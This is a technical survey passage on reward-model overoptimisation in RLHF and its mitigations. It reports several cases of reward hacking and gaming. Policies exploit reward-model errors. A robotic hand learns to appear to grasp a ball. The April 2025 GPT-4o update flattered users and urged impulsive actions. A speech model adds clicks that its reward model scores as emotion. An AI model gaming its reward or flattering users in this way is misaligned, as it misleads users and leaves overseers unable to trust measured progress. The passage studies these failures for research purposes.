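The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recipe whose main reward comes from a generative reward model. This model compares each of the policy's answers with a fixed answer to the same prompt, and GRPO trains the policy on the results. The two answers appear in the same order throughout a group, so any bias toward the first position affects the whole group equally and cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. Scoring each answer separately worked less well, because the scores within a group covered only about a quarter of the available range.

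Human raters preferred Beam to GLM 5.2, a rival model, 56.3% of the time, and evaluations during development had predicted 56.5%. Beam was trained with the third version of the recipe. With the first version, the policy's results peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model.

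## What happens when the reward model is wrong

Policy gradient training can raise the reward model's score even when that score doesn't match what people prefer. If the reward model overrates some kind of completion, training makes that kind more common. The policy then drifts towards text unlike the examples people labelled, where the reward model makes more mistakes.

### How training finds the mistakes

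In the three-completion example, A, B and C had rewards of 1, 0 and 3. Suppose these are the reward model's scores, and C's true reward is −1 because C is a fluent answer with a dangerous error in it. The best policy under the KL penalty depends only on the scores and the reference model, so it is the same as before:

| $\beta$ | Probability of C | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
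| Very large | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 1.34 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 2.36 | −0.47 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | −1.00 |

In this example, every step makes the policy worse. Real training usually improves the policy before making it worse, because the reward model's worst mistakes tend to be on completions that the reference model rarely writes. If the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.48 and 0.02, the true reward rises from 0.48 to 0.53 as $\beta$ falls to 2, then drops to 0.43 at $\beta = 1$ and −0.36 at $\beta = 0.5$. The predicted reward rises throughout, from 0.56 to 2.28.

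A short calculation shows when the turn comes. Write $\lambda = 1/\beta$ for the strength of optimisation and $\pi_\lambda$ for the best policy at that strength. Differentiating its formula gives $\frac{d}{d\lambda} \pi_\lambda(y) = \pi_\lambda(y)\,\big(r_\phi(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r_\phi]\big)$. Multiplying by the true reward $r^*(y)$ and summing over completions gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r^*] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(r^*, r_\phi)$$

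The true reward rises as long as the policy's higher-scoring completions tend to have higher true rewards. If that relation reverses, further optimisation lowers the true reward. The training curve does not show this change, because the same formula gives the predicted reward's rate of change as the variance of the scores, which is never negative. Accuracy on held-out comparisons does not reveal it either, because those comparisons contain the kind of text people labelled, which can differ from what the policy writes later.

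Researchers call it overoptimisation when further training raises the reward model's score while the true reward falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. "Reward hacking" is a looser term for a policy getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward.

### Errors in the model and errors in the labels

A reward model can mispredict what raters would say, or it can predict them correctly when they reward something the developers did not want. More labels of the same kind correct the first problem, but in the second case they only train the model to reproduce the raters' mistakes more accurately.

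The summarisers learned to copy whole sentences because raters rewarded the wrong thing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives another example, in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. The raters could judge only what they saw, so they rewarded the appearance of a grasp. Text poses the same danger, because a rater who cannot check a claim has little to judge it by except how confidently it is worded.

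A policy may learn to write overly long answers for either of two reasons. Raters may like long answers more than they should, or the reward model may learn that longer answers were better among the labelled texts and apply that pattern to lengths that nobody labelled. Gao and colleagues saw trained policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

Flattery became a public problem in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the update had made the model try to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. The training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and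 other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up data. But predicting users' approval more accurately would not have helped, because many users approve of answers that agree with them.

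### Measuring overoptimisation

Tracking the true reward during training requires many human judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a large "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of completions, always marking the completion with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each.

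They used two methods of optimisation, PPO without a KL penalty and best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ completions and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Under both, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

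The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. A larger $a$ means faster early gains, and a larger $b$ means that the reward model's errors start to lower the gold score sooner. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold score for best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = a/2b$, and it returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, where its value is $b\,d$, and it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

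Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying out many. The one for reinforcement learning can't be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Since the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, this extended the range of KL divergence from 5.9 to 10.

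Larger reward models had a smaller $b$. In reinforcement learning, $a$ was almost the same for all sizes, so a larger reward model mainly delayed the decline and raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons improved the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. Four passes through the same comparisons gave no improvement over one, but four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

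In a comparison of only two policy sizes, the larger policy did not exploit the reward model faster. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

Random error alone cannot explain the decline. If the score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, the expected true gain is a fixed fraction of the predicted gain:

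$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, the policy gets 80% of the gain that the score predicts, however hard the program optimises. Because such noise never makes the true reward fall, Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the reward model's failures on unfamiliar text, such as rewarding length far outside the range in which longer text was better.

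The simulation leaves out rater error, because the gold model is right by definition. The gold and proxy models also had the same architecture, and the labels had no noise. Gao and colleagues warned that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the trends might not hold for policies that could.

### What later studies confirmed and revised

The rise and fall also occurs with newer models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) used a similar simulation and measured how often the gold model preferred a policy's answer to a reference answer. On AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, ordinary training with Dr. GRPO reduced this win rate from 37.8% to 26.9% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy. On summaries of Reddit posts, a policy of the same size improved from 27.3%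 to 66.9%. Whether a run ends past the peak depends heavily on the task.

The decline also occurs without reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, and measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted these results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the balance between quality and distance but did not prevent overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

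Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Their model treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ such draws is on average about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log m}$ above the mean. A dataset of $M$ comparisons mentions at most $2M$ responses and says nothing about the others, so it cannot support a larger gain than picking the best of those $2M$. A KL divergence of $K$ limits the gain separately, to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Together, the two limits give

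$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A policy that moves much further than $K \approx \log(pM)$ has used up what the labels can teach it.

The attainable gain grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, $M$. Increasing $M$ from a thousand to a million raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 41%, so the attainable gain would rise by less than half.

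Aouad and colleagues tested this with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter gold model that labelled up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the experiment hardly distinguished between the two logarithmic forms for this proxy. It distinguished them better for the larger proxies with noise-free labels. Under either form, the returns from more labels diminish fast.

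The advice about $K$ probably does not carry over unchanged to policy gradients. Aouad and colleagues optimised by best-of-$n$ and by reweighting samples from the reference model, without training a policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same amount of optimisation. In one run by Ono and colleagues, the true reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100, whereas $\log M$ is only 14.6 even for their largest dataset, which has 2.3 million comparisons.

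### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can also fail even when it ranks every response correctly. Suppose it scores A, B and C at 1.00, 0.99 and 1.02 instead of 1, 0 and 3. The order is still right, but the gradient on C's logit shrinks from 0.38 to 0.0038. Training would need roughly a hundred times as many steps at the same learning rate, and a small KL penalty could outweigh the reward.

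Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, a study from Princeton, turned this observation into theorems. The key quantity is the reward variance, which measures how widely the reward model's scores differ among the completions that the policy is likely to write. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

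$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

A thousandfold reduction in the variance therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. The bound holds for any differentiable network that computes token probabilities with a softmax, and for the true reward as well as the predicted one. It assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps.

Another theorem is that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The inaccurate model makes training fast because it gives one good completion a far higher score than all the others, even though it ranks the others wrongly. This proof also assumes that each completion has its own logit, which is true in the three-completion example but not in a real network. It doesn't show that such reward models are common.

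Razin and colleagues tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, using an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained reward models on different mixtures of comparisons between the policy's own completions and comparisons between ready-made answers from a public dataset. They also compressed the true reward, keeping every ranking but bringing the completions' scores closer together. All the scores were on a common scale.

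| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's completions | Accuracy on ready-made answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's completions | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on ready-made answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

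Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner in the runs that used learned models, and it could decline.

After one pass of training, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the reward model's variance, −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's completions, and 0.94 with an average of the two. The negative correlation is not a general rule, because the test used only six reward models and the researchers had built one of them to be accurate but to train the policy slowly. In another test, with public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own score the most, but the model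 was too inaccurate to raise the true reward equally well. The best reward model also differed from one policy to another.

Best-of-$n$ sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. This helps explain why Malik and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy predicted best-of-16 results better than PPO results. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which would undo a uniform compression of them.

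### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

In a later Princeton study, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) asked which mistakes in the scores hurt a policy gradient. Their theory assumes a single prompt with a finite set of completions, a softmax policy whose logits are linear in its parameters, exact gradients and infinitely small steps. In the simplest case, where the completions share no features, each logit changes at the rate $p_i(R_i - J)$, as in the three-completion example.

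Under that formula, some mistakes are harmless. If the average score is 1.1 and the reward model gives a bad completion 0.5 when it deserves 0, the completion still loses probability. A mistake about a very improbable completion also has little effect at first, because $p_i$ multiplies the whole expression. Shang and colleagues prove that such mistakes stay harmless for a training time $T$ if the affected completions are rare enough, but the required rarity depends exponentially on $T$. For an error of size 1 and features of length 1, keeping the policy within 0.01 of the correctly trained one requires an initial probability below about one in a million for $T = 1$, and below one in 20 billion for $T = 2$. The guarantee therefore doesn't rule out overoptimisation, in which initially rare completions eventually gain most of the probability.

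Some mistakes even speed up training. Suppose there are three possible completions. A is mediocre, with a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.6. B is bad, with a reward of −1 and a probability of 0.39. C is the best, with a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01. The average reward is 0.1, so A's logit grows at a rate of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and C's at only 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. C therefore loses probability although it has the highest reward. The policy concentrates on A, and once nearly all its completions are A, the gradient almost vanishes.

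If the reward model instead wrongly scores A at −1, the average falls to −0.98, C is the only completion above it, and C's probability rises from the start. Shang and colleagues prove that such a mistake can save an arbitrarily long time if C is rare enough at the start. The theorem assumes that the completions share no features. If A and C resemble each other, learning A may help the policy find C, so the mistake isn't necessarily useful. The same mechanism makes a seemingly moderate error harmful. If a common, bad completion gets a mediocre score, the policy can get stuck on it even when the best completion still has the highest score.

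Experiments with checkable rewards confirmed the effect. Qwen3-1.7B had to write answers that satisfied two constraints, and was trained with either a partial-credit reward of 0.5 for each constraint met or an all-or-nothing reward of 1 for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. In other cases partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so neither is always better.

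Standard accuracy counts all these mistakes equally. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware accuracy, which does not count a wrong ranking as a mistake if every worse answer still scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters against 13 reward models each and compared both measures with the gain in a simulated true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain better than standard accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. A developer choosing between reward models would still learn more from a short training run than from either measure.

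### Stronger KL penalties and fresh labels

The most common defence is to keep the policy close to the reference model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference model, whereas the penalty raised the proxy score at any given distance. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

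A penalty that is too weak does little to prevent overoptimisation. When Ono and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter policy to write summaries, the true reward collapsed at $\beta = 0.001$. At $\beta = 0.01$ it still peaked and then declined, and the final policy won 21.0% of comparisons, not much more than the 15.7% before reinforcement learning. Making the penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimisation also loses much of the improvement.

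Fresh labels address the cause, since people judge what the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If developers divide a run of distance $d$ into $k$ equal parts and train a new reward model before each, the final gold score is

$$R = d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k)$$

At the distance where a single run would peak, its gain is $b\,d$, and dividing the run into $k$ parts adds $b\,d \log k$. Three parts would give about 2.1 times the gain of a single run. This figure comes from a calculation rather than an experiment, and it assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. The formula must fail for large $k$, since it would otherwise give unlimited gains.

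The direct evidence is more modest. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, collecting labels during policy training improved the summarization policies but not the style policies. Razin and colleagues found that reward models trained on the policy's own completions were more accurate on such completions, and separated them better, than reward models trained on ready-made answers. This supports labelling what the policy writes, although the completions used to train those models all came from the starting policy.

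### Ensembles and information bottlenecks

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately on the same task. If three of them score a completion 3, 1 and −2, the disagreement suggests that the completion is unlike the labelled texts, and the program can use the lowest score or subtract a penalty for the spread. Ono and colleagues cite work by Coste and others in which ensembles reduced reward hacking. They also cite work by Eisenstein and others in which policies still exploited errors that all the members shared. For example, if raters like long answers, reward models trained on their labels will all overrate long answers.

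Results also depend on how large the ensemble's members are. Ono and colleagues trained four policies to write summaries, and all four did worse with an ensemble of three small reward models, limited in total size, than with a single reward model, though the ensemble did better on AlpacaFarm. With larger members, the ensemble still produced worse summaries for the smallest policy.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to stop the reward model from learning irrelevant features in the first place. Their method, InfoRM, converts each text into a short list of numbers with random noise added and computes the reward from that list alone. The loss has two parts:

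$$\text{Bradley-Terry loss} \;+\; \beta_{\text{IB}} \times \text{KL divergence of the noisy list from a fixed normal distribution}$$

Storing information about the text makes the list differ from the fixed distribution, which adds to the loss. The network therefore tends to keep a feature only if it improves the prediction of the labels enough to outweigh the added loss. This should remove accidental patterns, but it would not remove a preference for length or flattery that raters really have, because length and flattery would then predict the labels.

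Answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay far from the starting model's answers in the reward model's compressed representation, so Miao and colleagues replaced the usual KL penalty with a penalty on that distance. The policy can then change its wording freely as long as the answer's representation stays close to those of the starting model's answers.

They trained policies with PPO and asked GPT-4 to compare the answers. These are the results for InfoRM without the distance penalty, on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, as percentages of wins, ties and losses:

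| Opponent | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 71.1 / 15.5 / 13.4 | 69.7 / 24.4 / 5.9 |
| Standard reward model with KL penalty | 62.1 / 23.2 / 14.7 | 29.7 / 32.5 / 37.8 |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 46.2 / 36.2 / 17.6 | 53.1 / 29.5 / 17.4 |

InfoRM's gains over a standard reward model are large, but it lost to the ordinary KL penalty on harmless dialogue, and did so narrowly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as well. With the distance penalty added, the Qwen policy won 33.9% of those comparisons and lost 27.1%. GPT-4 both identified reward hacking and judged the final answers, so a flaw that GPT-4 overlooks would not show up in either.

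### Distrusting fragile advantages

Ono and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and alter the policy gradient instead. They ask how much the reward model would have to change to flip the sign of a completion's advantage, and with it the direction of the update. The score is $w \cdot h$, a weighted sum of the hidden state $h$. If $\bar h$ is the average hidden state of the completions for one prompt, the smallest change in $w$ that flips the sign for completion $j$ has length

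$$\Delta_j = \frac{|\hat A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}$$

The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon / \Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ sets how much to distrust the reward model. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a completion with an advantage of 1 and a hidden state at distance 2 from the average has $\Delta = 0.5$, and its advantage shrinks to 0.6. If the advantage is only 0.1 and the distance is 1, then $\Delta = 0.1$, the multiplier is −1, and the update reverses direction. A completion farther from the average therefore needs a larger advantage before the policy learns to write more like it.

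The table shows how often the gold judge preferred the policy's answer to a human-written one:

| | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 35.6% | 37.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 89.9% | 26.9% |
| Ensemble of three | 6.1% | 59.6% | 81.8% | 38.3% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% |

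SignCert-PO helped most where ordinary training had failed. It made no difference to summaries by the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, for which BSPO, a method that modifies the reward model's training, reached 78.3%. SignCert-PO added negligible computation, but it did not remove the need for the KL penalty, since training still collapsed at $\beta = 0.001$.

These figures probably overstate how well all the methods work, because Ono and colleagues used the gold judge's judgments to choose each method's settings. A developer would have to pay people for that information. The gold judge also set the standard of quality for the training labels, so the experiment could not test the effect of raters' errors.

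Probably none of these techniques would have caught the problem with the GPT-4o update, because users really did approve of agreeable answers; the reward model was not wrongly predicting that they would. OpenAI responded mainly by changing its pre-release process. It said it would add evaluations for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when measured results look good.

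## Whether the reward model could be differentiated directly, or left out

A reward model is a neural network, so backpropagation can compute the gradient of its score with respect to the numbers that represent a text. Only the sampling of tokens keeps that gradient from reaching the policy. Replacing the sampling with a smooth approximation lets an inexact gradient reach the policy. Developers can also avoid the policy gradient by training directly on the human preference comparisons, or by sampling several completions and keeping the one with the highest score.

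### What the reward model's gradient contains

A network represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers stored as one row of a table $E$. If $y$ is a list with a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, the token's embedding is $y^\top E$. The gradient of the score with respect to $y$ estimates, for every token in the vocabulary, how the score would change if a little of that token were mixed in. REINFORCE uses the score but not this gradient.

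*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) compares score-function estimators, such as REINFORCE, with pathwise estimators. A score-function estimator only needs the output probabilities to be differentiable in the parameters. A pathwise estimator differentiates the reward through the output back to the parameters, which typically gives it a lower variance. But the output must then be a smooth function of the parameters and of random noise whose distribution doesn't depend on the parameters.

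### The Gumbel-softmax relaxation

The Gumbel-softmax relaxation puts token sampling into that form in two steps. The first step separates the randomness from the parameters. For each token $i$, the program draws a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1, computes $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$, called Gumbel noise, and adds it to the token's logit $\ell_i$. Choosing the token with the largest sum selects each token with exactly its softmax probability.

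The second step replaces the choice of the largest sum, which changes abruptly, with a softmax:

$$\tilde y_i = \frac{e^{(\ell_i + g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(\ell_j + g_j)/\tau}}$$

The result is a soft token, a mixture of all the tokens with weights that add up to one. The temperature $\tau$ sets how evenly the weights spread.

In the *Avatar* example, "fantasy", "adventure" and "musical" had probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so their logits can be −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. If the random numbers are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5, the noise is −0.19, 1.03 and 0.37, and the sums are −0.70, −0.17 and −1.94. Ordinary sampling would return "adventure". The soft token depends on the temperature:

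| Temperature | "fantasy" | "adventure" | "musical" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

The program feeds the mixed embedding $\tilde y^\top E$ back to the policy to produce the next soft token. It then passes the whole sequence of mixed embeddings to the reward model, so the chain rule gives the gradient of the score with respect to the policy's parameters.

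Suppose the reward is 3 for "fantasy", 2 for "adventure" and 0 for "musical", and that the reward model scores a mixture by the weighted average. These are the gradients on the three logits:

| | "fantasy" | "adventure" | "musical" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient of the expected reward | +0.36 | −0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gumbel-softmax, this draw, $\tau = 1$ | +0.29 | −0.08 | −0.21 |
| REINFORCE after drawing "adventure", no baseline | −1.20 | +1.40 | −0.20 |
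| REINFORCE after drawing "adventure", baseline 2.4 | +0.24 | −0.28 | +0.04 |

The relaxed gradient is close to the exact one after a single draw because the reward model's derivative shows that "fantasy" is better, even though the draw was "adventure".

However, the relaxed gradient is biased, so averaging over more samples does not make it converge to the exact gradient. For two equally likely tokens whose rewards differ by 1, the exact gradient with respect to the better token's logit is 1/4, but the Gumbel-softmax gradient averages 1/6 at temperature $\tau = 1$. A lower temperature reduces the bias but raises the variance.

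### The straight-through estimator

A mixture of "fantasy" and "adventure" is not a word, and neither network has learned to read one. The straight-through estimator therefore uses a real token to compute the score and the soft token to compute the gradient:

$$y_{\text{ST}} = y_{\text{hard}} - \mathrm{sg}(\tilde y) + \tilde y$$

Here $y_{\text{hard}}$ has a 1 for the token with the largest weight and 0 for the others, and $\mathrm{sg}$ (stop-gradient) makes $\tilde y$ a constant when differentiating. In the example, the value is (0, 1, 0) because the two soft tokens cancel, so both networks receive "adventure". The derivative equals the derivative of $\tilde y$ because the other two terms have zero derivative.

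*Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, a 2023 conference paper, shows that the straight-through estimator works as a first-order approximation of the true gradient. It follows the slope at the current token as if the score changed in a straight line towards every other token. If the score is 2 at "adventure" and 3 at "fantasy" but first falls on the way from one to the other, the slope at "adventure" points the wrong way and the update makes "fantasy" less likely. Reward models train only on real tokens, so nothing in their training prevents such dips. The paper also proposes a second-order version, ReinMax, which did better on structured prediction and generative modelling.

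*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) addresses the same mismatch in diffusion language models, which write text by filling in masked positions. Its method gives the reward model a weighted mix of the soft and hard embeddings, with a weight that adapts at each position.

### What direct differentiation requires

A gradient through the reward model is available only if the reward has a useful derivative. A reward from a person, a unit test or an answer checker does not have one. The reward model must also use the policy's vocabulary, because a network that splits text into different tokens cannot take a mixture of the policy's tokens as input.

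The method also needs more memory. REINFORCE can generate a completion without keeping the intermediate results, then compute the gradient in one pass over the fixed text. With soft tokens, the gradient passes back through the reward model and every generation step, so the program has to store or recompute the intermediate results of both.

Soft inputs can make training unstable, too. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) trains models that think in Gumbel-softmax mixtures instead of words. Training collapsed when the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.25, and also when sampling included the least probable tokens. The paper attributes both collapses to mixtures unlike any embedding the model saw in pretraining.

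Asadulaev and colleagues argue that policy gradients lose less without these methods than one might expect. In a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, each position takes information from earlier ones through attention. Ordinary backpropagation carries gradients through attention and misses only the path through the sampled token. Their bound on the missing part is proportional to $\sqrt{H_t / \log |V|}$, where $H_t$ measures the policy's uncertainty about token $t$ and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The bound is small for most tokens, because a pretrained model usually predicts the next token with fairly high confidence. But it is largest where several tokens are plausible, which is also where a reward can change the policy's behaviour most.

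### GRADE: direct gradients for a language model

*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) compared direct differentiation with policy gradients on film reviews. Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, was trained to continue the opening of a review in a positive tone. The reward was the output of a sentiment classifier trained on 5,000 labelled reviews. The classifier was built on the same model so that the vocabularies matched. To save memory, the program kept only the 256 most probable tokens at each position.

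| Method | Test reward | Gradient variance |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE with straight-through estimation | 0.763 | 0.003 |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 |
| GRADE with soft tokens | 0.590 | 68.44 |
| PPO | 0.510 | not given |

Nel concludes that direct gradients are simpler, more stable and more effective than reinforcement learning. The table supports this conclusion only for the straight-through version. The table also contradicts one of the paper's propositions, that under mild conditions the Gumbel-softmax gradient never has a higher variance than the policy gradient. The soft-token version had a variance more than a thousand times that of REINFORCE, and its gradients sometimes exploded.

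The low variance of the straight-through version is hard to interpret. The text calls the reported variances standard deviations, which would make the difference in variance far larger. More importantly, variance depends on the size of the gradient. Dividing every reward by 10 would cut REINFORCE's variance by a factor of 100 without making its direction any more reliable. Wei and colleagues' noise scale, which corrects for the size of the gradient, would have been a fairer measure.

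The reward comparison also has problems. All methods used the same learning rate and ran for 250 updates of 16 completions, or 4,000 completions, compared with 2 million in Ziegler and colleagues' runs. The REINFORCE policy's KL divergence from the reference model stayed near zero, while the straight-through policy's reached 10 to 12. REINFORCE had therefore hardly changed the model, and a higher learning rate or a longer run might have closed the gap in reward. REINFORCE also took about one hour, compared with two for GRADE.

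GRADE used the same classifier for the training reward and the test reward, and nobody judged the text. Ziegler and colleagues' policy reached 99.97% on a similar classifier by writing gibberish, so a higher sentiment score does not establish that the reviews were better. GRADE shows that a gradient can pass through 64 generated tokens and raise a score, but a single task with a sentiment classifier is weak evidence of how the method would work with a model of human preference.

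### DiffRO: direct gradients for speech

The method has had more testing in speech synthesis, where many systems now use a language model to turn text into speech tokens and two further networks to turn those tokens into sound. In *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system*, Gao, Du and Zhang (2025) trained a network to recognise the original text from the speech tokens alone, so training the language model did not require synthesising sound. The reward was the log-probability this network gave to the correct text. Their method, DiffRO, used the Gumbel-softmax to pass the gradient back to the language model.

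They tested it on CosyVoice 2, a system from Alibaba, and measured the errors with separate speech recognisers that listened to the finished audio. The table gives the percentage of words wrong, with DPO standing for direct preference optimisation:

| | Chinese | English | Difficult sentences | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 1.56 | 2.75 | 6.91 | 9.13 | 7.43 |
| Original system with DiffRO | 0.78 | 1.89 | 5.58 | 6.36 | 5.41 |
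| Fine-tuned on five speakers | 1.50 | 4.26 | 7.90 | 20.2 | 11.1 |
| Fine-tuned, then DPO | 1.27 | 3.28 | 6.74 | 10.4 | 9.12 |
| Fine-tuned, then DiffRO | 1.09 | 2.57 | 5.83 | 8.38 | 6.35 |

This is stronger evidence than GRADE's because the evaluation did not use the reward model. Alibaba's larger *CosyVoice 3* (2025) also uses DiffRO.

In another experiment, Gao, Du and Zhang tried to control the sound quality, which a reward network predicted from the tokens on a five-point scale. With a target of 2, the predicted quality fell from 3.82 to 2.20, but the measured quality of the audio barely changed, from 3.84 to 3.77. The later networks in the system had learned to produce clean sound, so they removed the noise. Because the gradients did not pass through these networks, training optimised the predicted quality without much effect on the quality of the final audio.

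*Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), from the same speech team, compared DiffRO with GRPO, using speech recognition as the reward for both. DiffRO reduced the error rate from 4.28% to 3.42% in Chinese and from 6.07% to 5.69% in English, while GRPO reached 3.71% and 5.97%. GRPO also deteriorated quickly after about 1,500 steps, while DiffRO remained stable. But DiffRO's voices were slightly less similar to the intended speakers than GRPO's.

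Combining GRPO with DiffRO gave the best results. GRPO can use rules that have no derivative, such as one that discourages slow speech, which systems otherwise tend to produce because it is easier to recognise. With that rule, the combined method reached 3.33% and 5.28%. The combination worked only when DiffRO's gradient was limited to samples with a positive advantage, because gradients from broken samples, such as endlessly repeated sounds, were harmful.

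Differentiating the reward model directly does not prevent overoptimisation. In *RRPO*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) used DiffRO to make speech more emotional, but the system learned to add mouth clicks and harsh consonants, which the reward model scored as emotion. Twenty listeners rated its speech 3.65 out of 5 for emotion and 3.61 for naturalness, compared with 3.52 and 3.72 for ordinary fine-tuning. The difference in naturalness is within the margin of error. Retraining the reward model to be less confident and less sensitive to small disturbances raised the ratings to 3.78 and 3.81.

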